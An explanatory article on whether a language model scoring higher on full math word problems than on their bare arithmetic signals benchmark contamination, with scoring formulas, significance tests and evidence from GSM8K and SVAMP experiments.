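# Lower accuracy on isolated arithmetic than on full problems as a sign of benchmark contamination in language models

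## Benchmark problems, their arithmetic, and contamination

Benchmark contamination is the presence of test problems, their answers or close copies in a language model's training data. One proposed sign of it comes from comparing a model's accuracy on two versions of the same exercise. For example, GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems, contains a question about how much Weng earns for 50 minutes of babysitting at $12 an hour. The other version is just the calculation, 12 × (50/60), and the answer to both is 10. *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) uses this pair to show that a word problem tests two skills at once.

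The story problem tests both formulation, which some papers call abstraction, and calculation. Formulation means turning the words into an expression, which here requires noticing that the pay is per hour and the time is in minutes. The bare expression tests only calculation. So a model that answers 10 to the story but gets the expression wrong has succeeded at the full task and failed at part of it. One possible reason is that the babysitting question was in the model's training data, and the model recalled the 10 without calculating it.

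A single case proves little, because the model may have made a one-off mistake or reached the 10 by other steps. The solution published with the problem, in the copy on the dataset-hosting site Hugging Face, divides $12 by 60 to get $0.20 a minute and multiplies by 50, so it never uses the fraction 50/60. It is more informative to compare accuracy over a whole benchmark, between the full problems (the questions as published) and their isolated arithmetic (the same calculations as bare expressions, with the same numbers). Higher accuracy on the full problems is an inversion. Some researchers have read it as a sign of memorised answers, but that inference rests on its own assumptions.

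### Training and scoring

A language model learns by predicting text. Developers cut the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and adjust the model so that it assigns a high probability to each token given the tokens before it. In symbols, training minimises

L = −Σ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where the sum runs over the tokens of the training text. Developers search out nearly all available text for this stage, called pre-training, as Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026) describe in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*. The objective treats a benchmark like any other page. If the babysitting question and its solution are somewhere in the corpus, the final "10" is one more token to predict, and training on that page pushes up the probability of "10" after those words. Post-training follows. Developers tune the model on example answers written by people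 or by other models, and often apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives a reward for good results.

Mathematics benchmarks usually score only the final answer. For GSM8K, common evaluation software compares the last number in the response with the stored answer, as Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) describe in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Because the software ignores the working, it gives full credit for a correct final number even when the working is faulty, and it cannot distinguish an answer that the model worked out from one that it recalled.

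The evaluator also chooses whether the model writes out its reasoning before the final answer, which is called chain of thought. For the babysitting question, the model might first write that $12 an hour is $0.20 a minute. It can then use that result in predicting the text that follows, so it can do the calculation in small steps. Direct answering, which papers often label "no-CoT", requires the final answer at once, so any calculation has to happen inside the network before the answer begins. Either mode can be used for the full problem and for the isolated arithmetic. If the two are tested in different modes, the comparison measures the effect of written reasoning along with the effect of the story.

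### GSM8K, SVAMP and MATH

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI introduced GSM8K in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. The dataset has about 8,500 problems written by people. Each takes two to eight steps of addition, subtraction, multiplication or division, and a bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve them all. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for GSM8K* lists 7,473 training problems and 1,319 test problems. Developers may train on the training problems, and reported scores come from the test problems. The Weng problem is a training problem, so a model that recalls its answer has gained no unfair advantage, whereas recalling the answer to a test problem would inflate the score.

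GSM8K solutions are written in ordinary sentences, but each calculation also appears in a machine-readable annotation. Cobbe and colleagues added these annotations so that a calculator could do the arithmetic at test time. They also make it easy to extract the arithmetic from a problem, although they record only one solver's method and others may be just as good.

SVAMP has simpler problems, none above fourth-grade level. Patel, Bhattamishra and Goyal (2021), in *Are NLP Models really able to Solve Simple Math Word Problems?*, created its 1,000 problems by hand, as variations on 100 seed problems that each need a single operation. In one example, Jack has 8 pens, Mary has 5, and Jack gives Mary 3. Asking how many Jack has left calls for 8 − 3, while asking how many Mary has now calls for 5 + 3. Other variations reorder the story or add a number that the solver has to ignore. About three quarters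 of the problems need one operation and the rest need two, for an average of 1.24, so later papers, including Cheng and colleagues', are nearly right to describe SVAMP as a one-step benchmark. Every problem comes with its equation, so the isolated arithmetic is easy to obtain.

MATH is much harder. In *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) collected 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions, 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing. The problems cover seven subjects, from prealgebra to precalculus, and five levels of difficulty. Each solution ends in a boxed answer, which may be a fraction or an algebraic expression, and the scoring rules accept equivalent forms such as 0.5 and 1/2. Many papers use only MATH-500, a subset of 500 test problems. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) created it for *Let's Verify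 Step by Step* by keeping 500 random test problems for evaluation and moving the other 4,500 into their training set.

The comparison suits SVAMP and GSM8K better than MATH. A SVAMP problem reduces to one short expression and a GSM8K problem to a short chain of them. Many MATH problems do not reduce this way, because the difficulty lies in finding an approach. For example, one asks for the product of the real parts of the two solutions of x² + 2x = i, and a solver must do most of the mathematics before having an expression to evaluate.

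### Forms of contamination

Researchers define contamination in different ways. Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley (2024), in *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, count any leak that gives a signal of the correct answer to at least one test problem. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) uses a wider definition with three levels: exact copies of test problems, items with the same meaning, and items from the same distribution, such as another portion of the same benchmark. For the inference from an inversion, it matters only whether the training data could have supplied the final number, which is a narrower criterion than either definition. The table lists the main forms of contamination, using the Weng problem as if it were a test problem.

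| Form | What the model meets in training | Could it recall the 10? |
|---|---|---|
| Question with answer | The babysitting question and its solution | Yes |
| Question alone | The babysitting question without a solution | No, the 10 is absent |
| Reworded copy | A sitter who charges $12 an hour stays 50 minutes and receives $10 | Yes, if the new wording is close enough to trigger recall |
| Same template, other numbers | Weng earns $18 an hour, works 40 minutes and makes $12 | No, recall would produce 12 |
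| Answer met in later training | The question in post-training, with 10 as the target or the rewarded answer | Yes |

A benchmark's questions and answers can enter training data together by several routes. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists scraped repository files; blog posts and teaching materials that reproduce solutions; fine-tuning sets built from benchmark-like questions; and deliberate inclusion to raise a leaderboard score. GSM8K is exposed to the most direct route because its public files contain the answers next to the questions. Al-Lawati and colleagues add that a benchmark may also enter indirectly, through a derivative dataset or through distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another. A developer who filters out a benchmark's own files can therefore still train on its contents.

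Researchers disagree about whether training on test questions without their answers counts as contamination. Palavalli and colleagues generally exclude it, though they note that some earlier work does not. They class it as transductive learning, an established method in which a model sees the test inputs but not the labels. They accept that it will probably raise the score, because the model becomes familiar with the kind of text in the test. Familiar wording might well help the model formulate the problem, which would be a different advantage from having memorised the answer.

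Reworded copies are harder to keep out, because filters typically look for long runs of words or characters that a document shares with the benchmark, and a paraphrase breaks those runs. Lightman and colleagues ran such checks on their own mathematics data but declined to give strong guarantees, since people discuss MATH problems online and can rephrase them in ways that are hard to detect. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination*, report a continuing debate over whether rewording counts as contamination, because recall and reasoning are difficult to tell apart once the wording has changed. They count it as contamination, as does *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023). The case seems strong for mathematics problems, because the paraphrase has the same numbers and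 so the same answer.

When training problems resemble a test problem but use different numbers, a model can learn the method from them but not the answer. For example, a model that has seen many hourly-wage problems with minutes in them may have learned to multiply the wage by the minutes over 60, but it still has to do the calculation. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, define a semantic duplicate as a training item that differs from a test item on the surface but shares its logical structure, so that learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. They call training on such items soft contamination, and they call the result shallow generalization if the gains reach other problems in the same benchmark but not related benchmarks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) draws a similar distinction between "benchleaking",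 in which the test examples themselves enter training, and "benchmaxxing", in which a developer optimises toward a benchmark without using its test examples, for instance with synthetic lookalikes. Benchmaxxing can raise a score a good deal without giving the model any test answers to recall.

Reinforcement learning after pretraining can contaminate a model even if the model never reads the answers. Fine-tuning still trains the model to reproduce a written target, but in reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, software compares the model's final answer with a key and rewards a match. If a test problem is in the pool, training strengthens whatever produced the rewarded number, which may be sound reasoning or a bare association between question and answer. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) describes this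 stage as a largely overlooked source of contamination. Test material can easily enter post-training without any bad intent. For example, Lightman and colleagues published their training data, including material from the 4,500 MATH test problems they had moved into their training set. A developer who trains on that release and then reports a score on all 5,000 test problems has a contaminated result, while a score on MATH-500 avoids this particular leak.

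A model may see a test problem once among trillions of training tokens and still recall nothing usable from it. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026) cites a distinction that Magar and Schwartz drew in 2022 between memorization, the ability to reproduce data seen in pre-training, and exploitation, the ability to give correct answers on that data after fine-tuning. Here, a memorised answer requires enough of both for the model to produce the right number when given the question.

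### The effect on a score

People read a benchmark score as an estimate of how a model would do on new problems of the same kind. Memorised answers break that reading. Suppose a model can work out a fraction a of such problems, and has also memorised the answers to a fraction m of the test set, spread evenly over the problems it can and cannot solve. Its expected score is then

s = a + m(1 − a),

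and the overstatement is m(1 − a). With a = 0.6 and m = 0.2 the model scores 68% where 60% would be accurate, which on GSM8K's test set is about 106 undeserved correct answers. With a = 0.9 the same amount of memorisation adds only two points, since most of the memorised answers belong to problems that the model could solve anyway. Real memorisation is unlikely to be spread so evenly, and the formula is a guide to the direction of the error more than to its size.

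An error of several points matters because developers use these scores to choose between training methods, and buyers and policymakers use them to compare models. The direct way to check for contamination is to search the training data for the test problems, but Chen and colleagues point out that many developers keep that data proprietary, so outsiders must infer contamination from a model's behaviour. The inversion is appealing partly because testing for it requires only the benchmark, its arithmetic written out as expressions, and permission to query the model.

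## The argument from inversion to memorised answers

The argument that an inversion is a sign of memorised answers has four steps:

1. Solving a full problem requires both formulation and arithmetic.
2. A task that requires two skills cannot be easier than either skill alone.
3. So a model that is more accurate on full problems than on their isolated arithmetic must reach some of its answers by another route.
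4. Recalling a memorised answer is one such route.

For school word problems, the opening premise is nearly a description of the task. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a paper on the validity of benchmarks, lists reading comprehension, logical reasoning and arithmetic as the skills GSM8K requires. Cheng and colleagues also found signs inside several models that they formulate a problem before calculating the answer.

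A task that requires two skills cannot be easier than one of those skills alone, by a rule of probability. If A is the event that the model formulates a problem correctly and B the event that it calculates correctly, then P(A and B) ≤ P(B), however A and B are related. So a model that gets 45% of the calculations right can solve at most 45% of the full problems by formulating and calculating, even if it formulates every problem correctly.

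Applying this rule to two benchmark scores also requires that B have the same probability in both settings. That condition fails if, for example, a model solves the babysitting story in dollars per minute but gets 12 × (50/60) wrong.

The last step establishes only that recall is possible. An inversion would point to recall in particular only if the other routes were rare.

### The inference on single problems

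In *We-Math*, Qiao, Tan and colleagues (2024) drew a similar inference from single problems. They tested models on visual mathematics problems that experts had split into one-step sub-problems. They wrote the probability of solving the whole problem as the product of the probabilities of solving the parts, times a factor for the reasoning that joins them. None of these can exceed 1, so the whole should never be easier than any of its parts. When a model solved a whole problem but failed one of the parts, they labelled the case "rote memorization".

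Because model answers are unstable, Qiao and colleagues also proposed a looser count, in which a two-step problem gets the label only if the model fails both parts. Even on this count, nearly 36% of the multi-step problems that one model, G-LLaVA-13B, answered correctly got the label. The questions were multiple-choice, so some of these cases may be lucky guesses, although they included an "uncertain" option to discourage guessing.

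Random slips seriously distort a count of the problems that a model solves in full but gets wrong as bare arithmetic. Suppose a clean model has every skill that GSM8K requires but slips on a tenth of its answers, independently in the two versions. About 119 of the 1,319 test problems will fall into this group and look like memorised answers. About as many will show the reverse pattern, so accuracy will be about the same in both versions, with no inversion. Comparing accuracy over the whole benchmark avoids the problem because these slips cancel out.

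Errors in the steps a model writes down may also suggest memorisation. *Faith and Fate* (2023) uses the term "restoration error" for a step that has the correct value although the calculation leading to it is wrong, and takes a high rate of these errors to suggest memorisation. In its experiments with four-digit by two-digit multiplication, 82.3% of the correct final answers came with at least one error in the working. It suggests that pre-training text may contain many products without their intermediate steps. This is plausible for some products, but there are 810,000 such multiplications, and it seems unlikely that most are common on the web. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for restoration errors in later models and found them only in cases of likely contamination. However, all of its datasets included questions older than most of the models,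 so it had little chance of finding one that contamination could not explain.

Work on reading comprehension gives a clear example of a system reaching a correct answer by a route other than recall. Tang, Ng and Tung (2020), in *Do Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems Know How to Answer...*, took 1,000 questions that require two facts from supplied paragraphs and wrote out the two sub-questions for each. One question was in what year Guns N' Roses performed a promo for a film starring Arnold Schwarzenegger as a former New York detective. A system correctly answered 1999 but named the wrong film when asked for it separately.

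Two of the three systems that Tang and colleagues tested also showed an inversion in their aggregate scores. DFGN, for example, matched the reference answer exactly on 58.1% of the full questions but on only 54.6% and 49.3% of the two sets of sub-questions. Tang and colleagues attributed this to local pattern matching, since the words near the answer in the paragraph often resembled the words of the question. The systems did not need to remember the answer from training because it was in the supplied text.

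*Understanding and Improving Zero-shot Multi-hop Reasoning in Generative Question Answering* (2022) also started from the premise that a model must be able to answer the parts of a question to answer the whole, and found the same kind of exception. When its models could answer only the second of two sub-questions, they still answered the whole question 46% of the time without supporting text and 75% of the time with the right text.

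### A formula for the full score

The argument becomes more precise with a simple model of the score. Let a be formulation accuracy, c accuracy on the isolated arithmetic, and m the share of problems with memorised answers. Suppose that recall always produces the right number, and that the model has to formulate and calculate everything else. Full-problem accuracy is then

F = m + (1 − m)ac.

This is the earlier formula for an inflated score, with the product ac replacing the single letter that stood for the share of problems the model can work out.

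An evaluator who knows F and c but not a can still say something about m. Formulation accuracy cannot exceed 1, and setting a = 1 gives the highest score that a given m allows:

F ≤ m + (1 − m)c, and therefore m ≥ (F − c)/(1 − c).

For example, if a model scores 60% on the full problems and 45% on the arithmetic, then m is at least 0.15/0.55, or about 27%. On GSM8K's test set, that would be about 360 memorised answers. The bound is low because it assumes the model formulates every problem correctly. If a separate test showed that a = 0.8, the formula would give m = (F − ac)/(1 − ac) = 0.24/0.64, or 37.5%.

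The DINA model from educational testing, which *Applying Cognitive Diagnostic Models to Mechanics Concept Inventories* (2024) uses to analyse physics tests, assumes that a student needs all the skills an item requires, but allows for exceptions through two parameters. "Slip" is the probability of a wrong answer from a student who has the skills, and "guess" is the probability of a right answer from one who lacks them. Written as F = ac + m(1 − ac), the formula above has the same form, with no slips and with recall in place of guessing. A guess parameter covers every way of answering correctly without the skills, and so does m when an evaluator estimates it from real scores. Calling m the share of memorised answers therefore assumes that recall is the only such way.

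### The assumptions behind the bound

Apart from the absence of other routes, the calculation rests on three assumptions:

- The arithmetic is equally hard inside the full problem and on its own.
- Formulation and arithmetic succeed or fail independently of each other.
- Whether a model has memorised an answer is independent of how difficult the problem is.

The formula for F multiplies a by c, which is correct only if formulation and arithmetic are independent. They may well not be, since a problem with a complicated story often has a long calculation too. With a = 0.8 and c = 0.6, the product is 48%, but the share of problems on which a model succeeds at both could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. The lower bound on m does not require independence because it uses the largest possible overlap, in which the model correctly formulates every problem whose arithmetic it can do.

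Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues (2024) provide some evidence on whether such products predict real scores. In *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal*, they chained pairs of GSM8K problems so that the answer to the first became a number in the second. Let S₁ and S₂ be a model's accuracies on the first and second problems when they are asked separately. If the two are independent, the model's accuracy on the chained pairs should be S₁ × S₂. Most models scored lower, from 1.1 points below the prediction for GPT-4o to 37.3 points below for the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. Hosseini and colleagues attributed the shortfall to distraction by the extra text and poor reasoning on the second problem, not to leaked test answers. If the story in a word problem distracts a model from its arithmetic in the same way, its full-problem score will fall and an inversion will be less likely. The bound on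 m would then be too low, which errs on the safe side.

Without the assumption about difficulty, there is still a lower bound on the share of memorised problems, but it is weaker. If the model solves a full problem without recall, it can do the arithmetic in it, so F can exceed c only if the model has memorised answers to some problems whose arithmetic it gets wrong. These problems must make up at least F − c of the test, which is the inversion gap itself. In the example, 15% would be enough if every memorised answer were to a problem of this kind. The figure of 27% assumes that the memorised answers are spread evenly, so that the model could have done the arithmetic anyway in 45% of the memorised problems. If the memorised problems are mostly easy ones, the true share is above 27%. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (2026) faces the same difficulty in estimating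 what a model would have scored without contamination. One of its estimators gives less weight to items that the model has probably memorised. Another predicts whether the model would have solved those items anyway, to correct for contamination that is correlated with success.

In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (2025), Greenblatt reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, answering directly, got 80% to 90% of problems right on MATH and on past papers of two American competitions, and that its success rate was unrelated to the problems' rated difficulty. Greenblatt took this as strong evidence of contamination, since a model that works out its answers should do worse on harder problems. This result suggests that recall can be roughly even across difficulty levels when contamination is heavy. It is less clear whether this holds for light contamination, where a model may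 memorise only the problems that people copy most often.

The assumption of equal difficulty matters most. The model's arithmetic accuracy inside stories, c′, may be higher than c because the story suggests an easier calculation than the one the evaluator extracted. The correct bound is then (F − c′)/(1 − c′). With F = 0.60, it falls from 27% to 11% if c′ is 0.55, and to zero if c′ is 0.60. If the model also formulates some problems incorrectly, c′ must be higher still to explain the score without memorised answers. With a = 0.8, the model would need c′ = 0.75 to score 60%, which is 30 points above its accuracy on isolated arithmetic.

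Contamination can also raise accuracy on the isolated arithmetic. GSM8K's published solutions contain annotated calculations with their results, so a model that trained on the test solutions may have seen some of the same calculations. This would shrink the gap between its accuracy on full problems and on isolated arithmetic, which would hide part of the contamination.

### When contamination produces an inversion

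An inversion means that F > c. Substituting the formula for F gives

m + (1 − m)ac > c,

m(1 − ac) > c(1 − a),

m > c(1 − a)/(1 − ac).

With a = 0.8 and c = 0.6, the threshold is 0.12/0.52, or about 23%. A model that has memorised a smaller share of the answers shows no inversion, although its score may still be badly inflated. If m = 0.15, the full score is 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.48, or about 56%. That is eight points above the 48% the model would score without memorised answers, but still below its 60% on the arithmetic, so the lack of an inversion doesn't prove that a benchmark is uncontaminated.

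The table gives the threshold for other values.

| Formulation accuracy (a) | c = 0.3 | c = 0.6 | c = 0.9 | c = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 15% | 38% | 78% | 98% |
| 0.80 | 8% | 23% | 64% | 95% |
| 0.95 | 2% | 7% | 31% | 83% |

The comparison is most sensitive for a model that formulates well and calculates badly. Such a model loses little accuracy when the arithmetic is embedded in a story, so even a few memorised answers can push its full score above its arithmetic score. As c approaches 1, the threshold approaches 100% for any a below 1. The largest possible gap, 1 − c, also shrinks, because F cannot exceed 1. A model that gets 99% of the arithmetic right can have an inversion gap of at most one percentage point.

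Whether a model answers directly or writes out its reasoning affects whether an inversion can appear. When Cheng and colleagues let four models reason in writing, accuracy on GSM8K's isolated arithmetic rose by 51 to 65 points. Llama-3 8B gained the most, nearly 65 points, so its accuracy when answering directly was at most about 35%. A strong model that is allowed to write out its reasoning makes few mistakes in school arithmetic, so its accuracy on full problems can hardly be higher, however many answers it has memorised.

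Direct answering leaves more room for memorised answers to raise accuracy. On Greenblatt's generated expressions, which have five to seven operations, Opus 4.5 was right only about 46% of the time when it had to answer at once. Recall should also be most useful in this mode, because it needs no working. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) similarly argues that memorised answers should narrow the gap between direct answering and written reasoning. The comparison therefore has the best chance of detecting memorised answers when the model answers both the full problem and the isolated arithmetic directly.

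### Testing whether the gap is larger than chance

A small inversion may be noise. Each full problem has its own isolated arithmetic, so the evaluator can compare the two results problem by problem. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends question-level differences of this kind for comparing two models, and the same reasoning applies to one model on two versions of a question. Here are invented results for the 1,319 problems in GSM8K's test set:

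| | Arithmetic right | Arithmetic wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Full problem right | 600 | 180 |
| Full problem wrong | 120 | 419 |

The model solves 780 full problems (59.1%) and 720 pieces of arithmetic (54.6%), so the inversion gap is 60/1,319, or 4.5 points. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the 300 problems on which the two versions disagree. As *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) explains in applying it to two scoring methods, the pairs that agree carry no information about a difference. If the model were equally accurate on both versions, each disagreement would be as likely to go one way as the other, like the toss of a coin. The difference between the two counts would then have a standard deviation of √300, or about 17.3. The observed difference is 60, so

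z = (180 − 120)/√(180 + 120) ≈ 3.5.

Chance alone would produce a difference this large, in either direction, about once in 1,900 trials. Some versions of the test subtract 1 from the difference as a continuity correction, which lowers z only to 3.4. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) compared several versions and preferred the asymptotic test used here and a variant called mid-p over the exact conditional test. The choice between them makes little difference with 300 disagreements.

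A test that ignored the pairing and treated the two scores as coming from separate sets of problems would waste information, giving a z of only about 2.4. Pairing helps because a model that gets one version right is more likely to get the other right, which cancels out much of the variation between problems. According to *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018), Dietterich reached a similar conclusion for comparisons of machine-learning classifiers and preferred McNemar's test to a test on the difference of two proportions.

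A z of 3.5 shows that the model is more accurate on the full problems than on the isolated arithmetic, but the cause could be memorised answers or stories that make the arithmetic easier. Some of the 180 problems in the top right cell will be there because of slips, so the cell is not a list of memorised answers. Under the formula's assumptions, m is at least 60/599, or about 10%.

Other paired tests for contamination have a clearer baseline. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) compares each question in its original wording with a paraphrase that requires the same skill. A clean model should do equally well on both, so any advantage for the original wording is suspicious. A bare expression requires less than the full problem, so a clean model should do worse on the full problem, but by an unknown amount. Moderate contamination can therefore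 go unnoticed in the comparison with arithmetic, whereas a paraphrase test might detect it.

### The weight of the evidence

Bayes' rule shows how far an inversion should change someone's opinion. Suppose an evaluator starts with a 30% probability that a model is contaminated. Suppose also that half of contaminated models show an inversion, and that 20% of clean models do. All three figures are invented. After seeing an inversion, the evaluator should believe in contamination with probability

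(0.3 × 0.5)/(0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.15/0.29 ≈ 0.52.

So the inversion raises the probability of contamination from 30% to 52%, which might justify a closer look but not an accusation. Finding no inversion would lower the probability only from 30% to 21%, because half of the contaminated models would not show one.

The probability of contamination depends mostly on how often clean models show an inversion. If only 5% of them did, the same finding would raise the probability to 81%, and at 2% to about 91%. If 50% did, the probability would stay at 30% and the finding would give no evidence of contamination. Improving detection would help less, because even if every contaminated model showed an inversion, a clean rate of 20% would limit the probability to 68%. Testing for statistical significance does not solve the problem either, since a clean model that really is better at arithmetic inside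 stories will show a significant inversion under McNemar's test on a large enough benchmark.

An evaluator can measure the clean rate by running the comparison on problems the models cannot have seen. *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026) did this for a different test, which gives a model the first part of a problem and checks whether it reproduces the rest. With 80% of the text supplied, the test flagged 6.2% of the problems from the 2026 AIME, an American competition held after every model in the study was released. The models could not have recalled these problems, so the matches were false alarms, and their rate depended heavily on how many words were left to complete. The clean rate for the inversion probably depends on the answering mode and the length of the calculations, so a rate measured on one-step SVAMP problems would be a poor guide to the rate on GSM8K.

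## Experiments that score the arithmetic separately

Cheng and colleagues wanted to know where models go wrong on word problems, and they mention contamination only in passing. They scored models separately on full problems and on the isolated arithmetic, and measured formulation in two ways. They tested seven instruction-tuned models, three from Meta's Llama-3 family (1B, 3B and 8B parameters) and four from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family (3B, 7B, 14B and 32B).

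### Four versions of each problem

The models answered the GSM8K test problems and all of SVAMP in four versions, which the table shows for the babysitting example.

| Version | Question | Correct answer | Skills needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full problem | Weng earns $12 an hour and works 50 minutes. How much does she earn? | 10 | Formulation and arithmetic |
| Isolated arithmetic | What is the value of 12 × (50/60)? | 10 | Arithmetic |
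| Formulation with numbers | The same story, but the model must give an expression | 12 × (50/60) | Formulation |
| Formulation with letters | Weng earns $x an hour and works y minutes. How much does she earn? | x × (y/60) | Formulation |

On a benchmark that may be contaminated, the version in letters gives a more reliable estimate of formulation accuracy than the version with numbers. Memorising the final answer, 10, doesn't help a model write the expression in letters, but a model that has memorised the published solution may have seen something close to the expression required in the version with numbers.

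SVAMP comes with equations, but Cheng and colleagues had to use OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to produce a single expression for each GSM8K problem. Given a problem and its published solution, GPT-4o-mini wrote a version of the story with letters in place of the numbers, an expression in those letters, and a list of the number each letter stood for. SymPy, an algebra software library, then substituted the numbers into the expression, evaluated it and compared the result with GSM8K's answer. Cheng and colleagues reviewed and corrected the failures by hand.

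This check matters because a model that correctly calculates a wrong expression is still marked wrong, which pushes the comparison towards a false inversion. One of the printed examples contains such an error. Someone has 10 litres of a drink that is two-thirds water, spills one litre, and adds the rest to 15 litres of a drink that is three-fifths water. The mixture contains 6 + 9 = 15 litres of water, but the printed expression divides by 100, as if the fractions were percentages, and gives 0.15. The check should have caught the error, so it may exist only in the printed table.

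An expression can give the correct answer and still be harder to solve than the story. In another example, Harriet is 21, Adrian is three times as old as Harriet, and Harriet is half as old as Zack. The question asks for their average age in three years, and the expression is (3 × 21 + 21 + 21/(1/2) + 9)/3, which equals 45. A solver who reads the story can find today's average, 42, and add 3, instead of adding 9 to the total before dividing by 3.

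Cheng and colleagues used almost the same response format for the full problems and the isolated arithmetic. For direct answers, both prompts required an integer after a fixed marker, with no working. Software then removed units and punctuation and checked for an exact match. The models used greedy decoding, which always selects the most probable next token, so each question produced one fixed answer.

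Formulation is harder to score, since many expressions are equivalent. SymPy compared the numerical expressions, and GPT-4o-mini judged the ones in letters. GPT-4o-mini agreed with human graders on 94% of 120 samples. Cheng and colleagues print two of the disagreements, and in both GPT-4o-mini accepted an expression that the graders had rejected, so the reported formulation accuracy may be slightly too high. Accuracy also varied with the choice of letters. Llama-3 8B formulated 45.7% of the GSM8K problems correctly with the usual letters, 42.8% with the same letters in reverse order and 41.0% with random ones. An evaluator who uses a measured formulation accuracy to calculate the memorised share, m, should therefore allow for an error of several points.

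### Results on GSM8K and SVAMP

On GSM8K with direct answering, the models were consistently better at formulation than at arithmetic. Cheng and colleagues concluded that weak arithmetic was by far the main reason for low scores on full problems. Formulation was still far from perfect, and the largest Qwen model got only 76.8% correct in letters.

On SVAMP, by contrast, even the 1B and 3B Llama models did well on the isolated arithmetic, often scoring higher on it than on either formulation or the full problem. This is the expected order, since the full problem includes the arithmetic and should be harder. A small model can do a single operation such as 76 − 25 in one step, while a GSM8K expression may require several operations before the model can write anything.

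Chain of thought changed the GSM8K scores a great deal. The table gives the gain over direct answering, in percentage points, for the four models that Cheng and colleagues compared.

| Version | Llama-3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Qwen2.5 32B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full problem | 64.8 | 68.5 | 58.4 | 59.7 | 62.8 |
| Isolated arithmetic | 64.8 | 60.5 | 51.2 | 58.2 | 58.7 |
| Formulation with numbers | 15.8 | 21.6 | 21.6 | 11.6 | 17.6 |
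| Formulation with letters | 11.0 | 13.2 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |

Gains this large mean the direct scores were low. Qwen2.5 7B, for example, can have solved at most 31.5% of the full problems and 39.5% of the arithmetic when it answered directly, so its accuracy on the arithmetic could have been well below its accuracy on the full problems.

However, the gains make an inversion in direct answering unlikely for two of the four models. With written reasoning, the full-problem score of Qwen2.5 7B rose by 8.0 points more than its arithmetic score. It could therefore have had an inversion in direct answering only if its arithmetic score with written reasoning was more than 8.0 points below its full-problem score. That would be surprising, because written steps make bare arithmetic much easier. The same reasoning applies to the 14B model, with a threshold of 7.2 points. The threshold is only 1.5 points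 for the 32B model and zero for Llama-3 8B, which gained equally on both versions, so the gains do not settle whether these two models had an inversion.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that the gains on full problems reflect improvements in both skills and "possible data leakage". They do not test for leakage, and even without it, a modest improvement in formulation can make accuracy rise more on full problems than on arithmetic. For example, if written reasoning raised formulation accuracy from 77% to 95% and arithmetic accuracy from 35% to 95%, and the two were independent, full-problem accuracy would rise from 27% to 90%, a gain of 63 points against 60 for arithmetic.

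Memorised answers that a model can recall at once should reduce the gain. If the model in this example had also memorised a fifth of the answers, its score would rise from 42% to 92%, a gain of only 51 points. None of the four models gained less on the full problems than on the arithmetic, which is weak evidence against heavy memorisation of that kind. Leakage might still increase the gain in another way. A model that had memorised the text of a published solution, but not the link from question to answer, could use that text only when allowed to write.

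### Evidence from inside the models

Accuracy scores cannot show whether a model formulates a problem and then calculates, so Cheng and colleagues also examined the internal activity of Llama-3 8B and the 7B and 14B Qwen models. Each layer of a language model updates a list of numbers, called the hidden state, at every position in the text. The model uses the hidden state at the last position to determine the next token.

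The first method, logit attribution, uses the hidden state at a given layer to score each token in the vocabulary. In Llama-3 8B, tokens for the correct operation, such as "+" or "add", began to reach the last position around layers 13 and 14. The two numbers from the story followed at layers 15 and 16, and the calculation began at layer 18.

These scores show what information is present, but not whether the model uses it. Activation patching tests that by copying part of the model's state from one run into another. Cheng and colleagues took pairs of stories with the same numbers and different operations. For example, someone with 5 apples "buys" 3 in one story, giving 8, and "eats" 3 in the other, giving 2. They ran the model on the second story but replaced its state at one layer with the state from the first. If D is the score of the answer 8 minus the score of the answer 2, the effect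 of the replacement is

e = (D_patched − D_second)/(D_first − D_second).

An effect of 0 means the replacement changed nothing, and an effect of 1 means it fully restored the preference for 8. The effect began to rise at about layer 13, where the operation had also appeared in the logit attribution results.

In the most informative experiment, Cheng and colleagues copied the model's state from one story into another that differed in both operation and numbers. The first story required 5 + 3 and the second 11 − 7. Copying the state from layer 13 or 14 made the answer 18 more likely, which is the result of applying the first story's addition to the second story's 11 and 7. Copying from layers 15 and 16 increasingly favoured 8, because the state now carried the first story's numbers as well as its operation. By layer 18, copying the state made the model answer 8.

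The operation also carried over from a story with letters. Copying the state from an x − y story into a 5 + 3 story moved the model's answer towards 2, the result of 5 − 3. In the Qwen models, the operation also appeared before the calculation, but at later layers. In the 7B model, the operation appeared at layers 18 to 20 and the calculation began at layer 22 or 23. In the 14B model, the operation appeared at layers 29 to 32 and the calculation began at layer 36.

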